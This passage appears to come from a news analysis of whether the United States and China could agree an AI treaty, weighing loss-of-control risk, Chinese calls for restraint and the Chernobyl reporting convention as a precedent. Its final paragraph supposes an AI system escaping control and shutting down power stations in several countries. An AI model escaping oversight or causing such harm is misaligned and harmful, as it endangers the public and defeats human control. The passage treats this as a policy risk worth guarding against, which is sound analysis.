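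In the right-hand column of the table, a leader with a 90% chance of winning should still prefer a treaty once the risk of losing control exceeds about 7%. A shared danger can therefore make up for a lack of parity if the leader thinks it is likely enough and much worse than defeat. American officials don't yet speak as if they see the danger that way. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April. A government that considers defeat nearly as bad as catastrophe belongs in the middle column, where it would stop only if the risk were very high.

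Chinese officials and advisers have talked more openly about restraint. Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, have called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development, and Chinese diplomats have suggested pausing it. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, considers these statements a performance meant to make America look bad. It is hard to tell from speeches whether he is right. A better test would be whether Chinese laboratories adopt stronger safeguards at home. The Economist reported in May that the laboratories had been comparatively lax.

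The two governments may also fear different things. American officials worry about Chinese open-weight models in the hands of hackers. China's leaders worry about loss of control too, but Lonergan notes that they also see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's security. A treaty against uncontrollable AI would address only the fears the two governments share. They could come to share more of them if both saw the same evidence from tests they both trusted, which is a practical reason to begin with common safety tests.

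Ding thinks "you only see real momentum after a tragic accident", and cites the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. The Soviet Union did not at first tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl explosion, and workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation two days later. Governments then moved fast, and within five months of the explosion they had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. It entered into force a month later, during the Cold War, with the Soviet Union among its first signatories.

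That convention resembles the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, but the convention is legally binding. The convention did not limit how many reactors a country could build or who could inspect them. An AI accident might likewise lead to a duty to report incidents long before it led to a limit on training.

An accident could also make agreement harder. Everyone knew where the Chernobyl reactor was and who ran it. If an AI system shut down power stations in several countries, investigators might need weeks to establish whether it had escaped or whether a criminal or a government had directed it. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese governments could blame each other, and either might speed up its own military AI programme if it suspected an attack. Joint rules for preserving records and investigating incidents would help only if the two governments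 had agreed on them beforehand.
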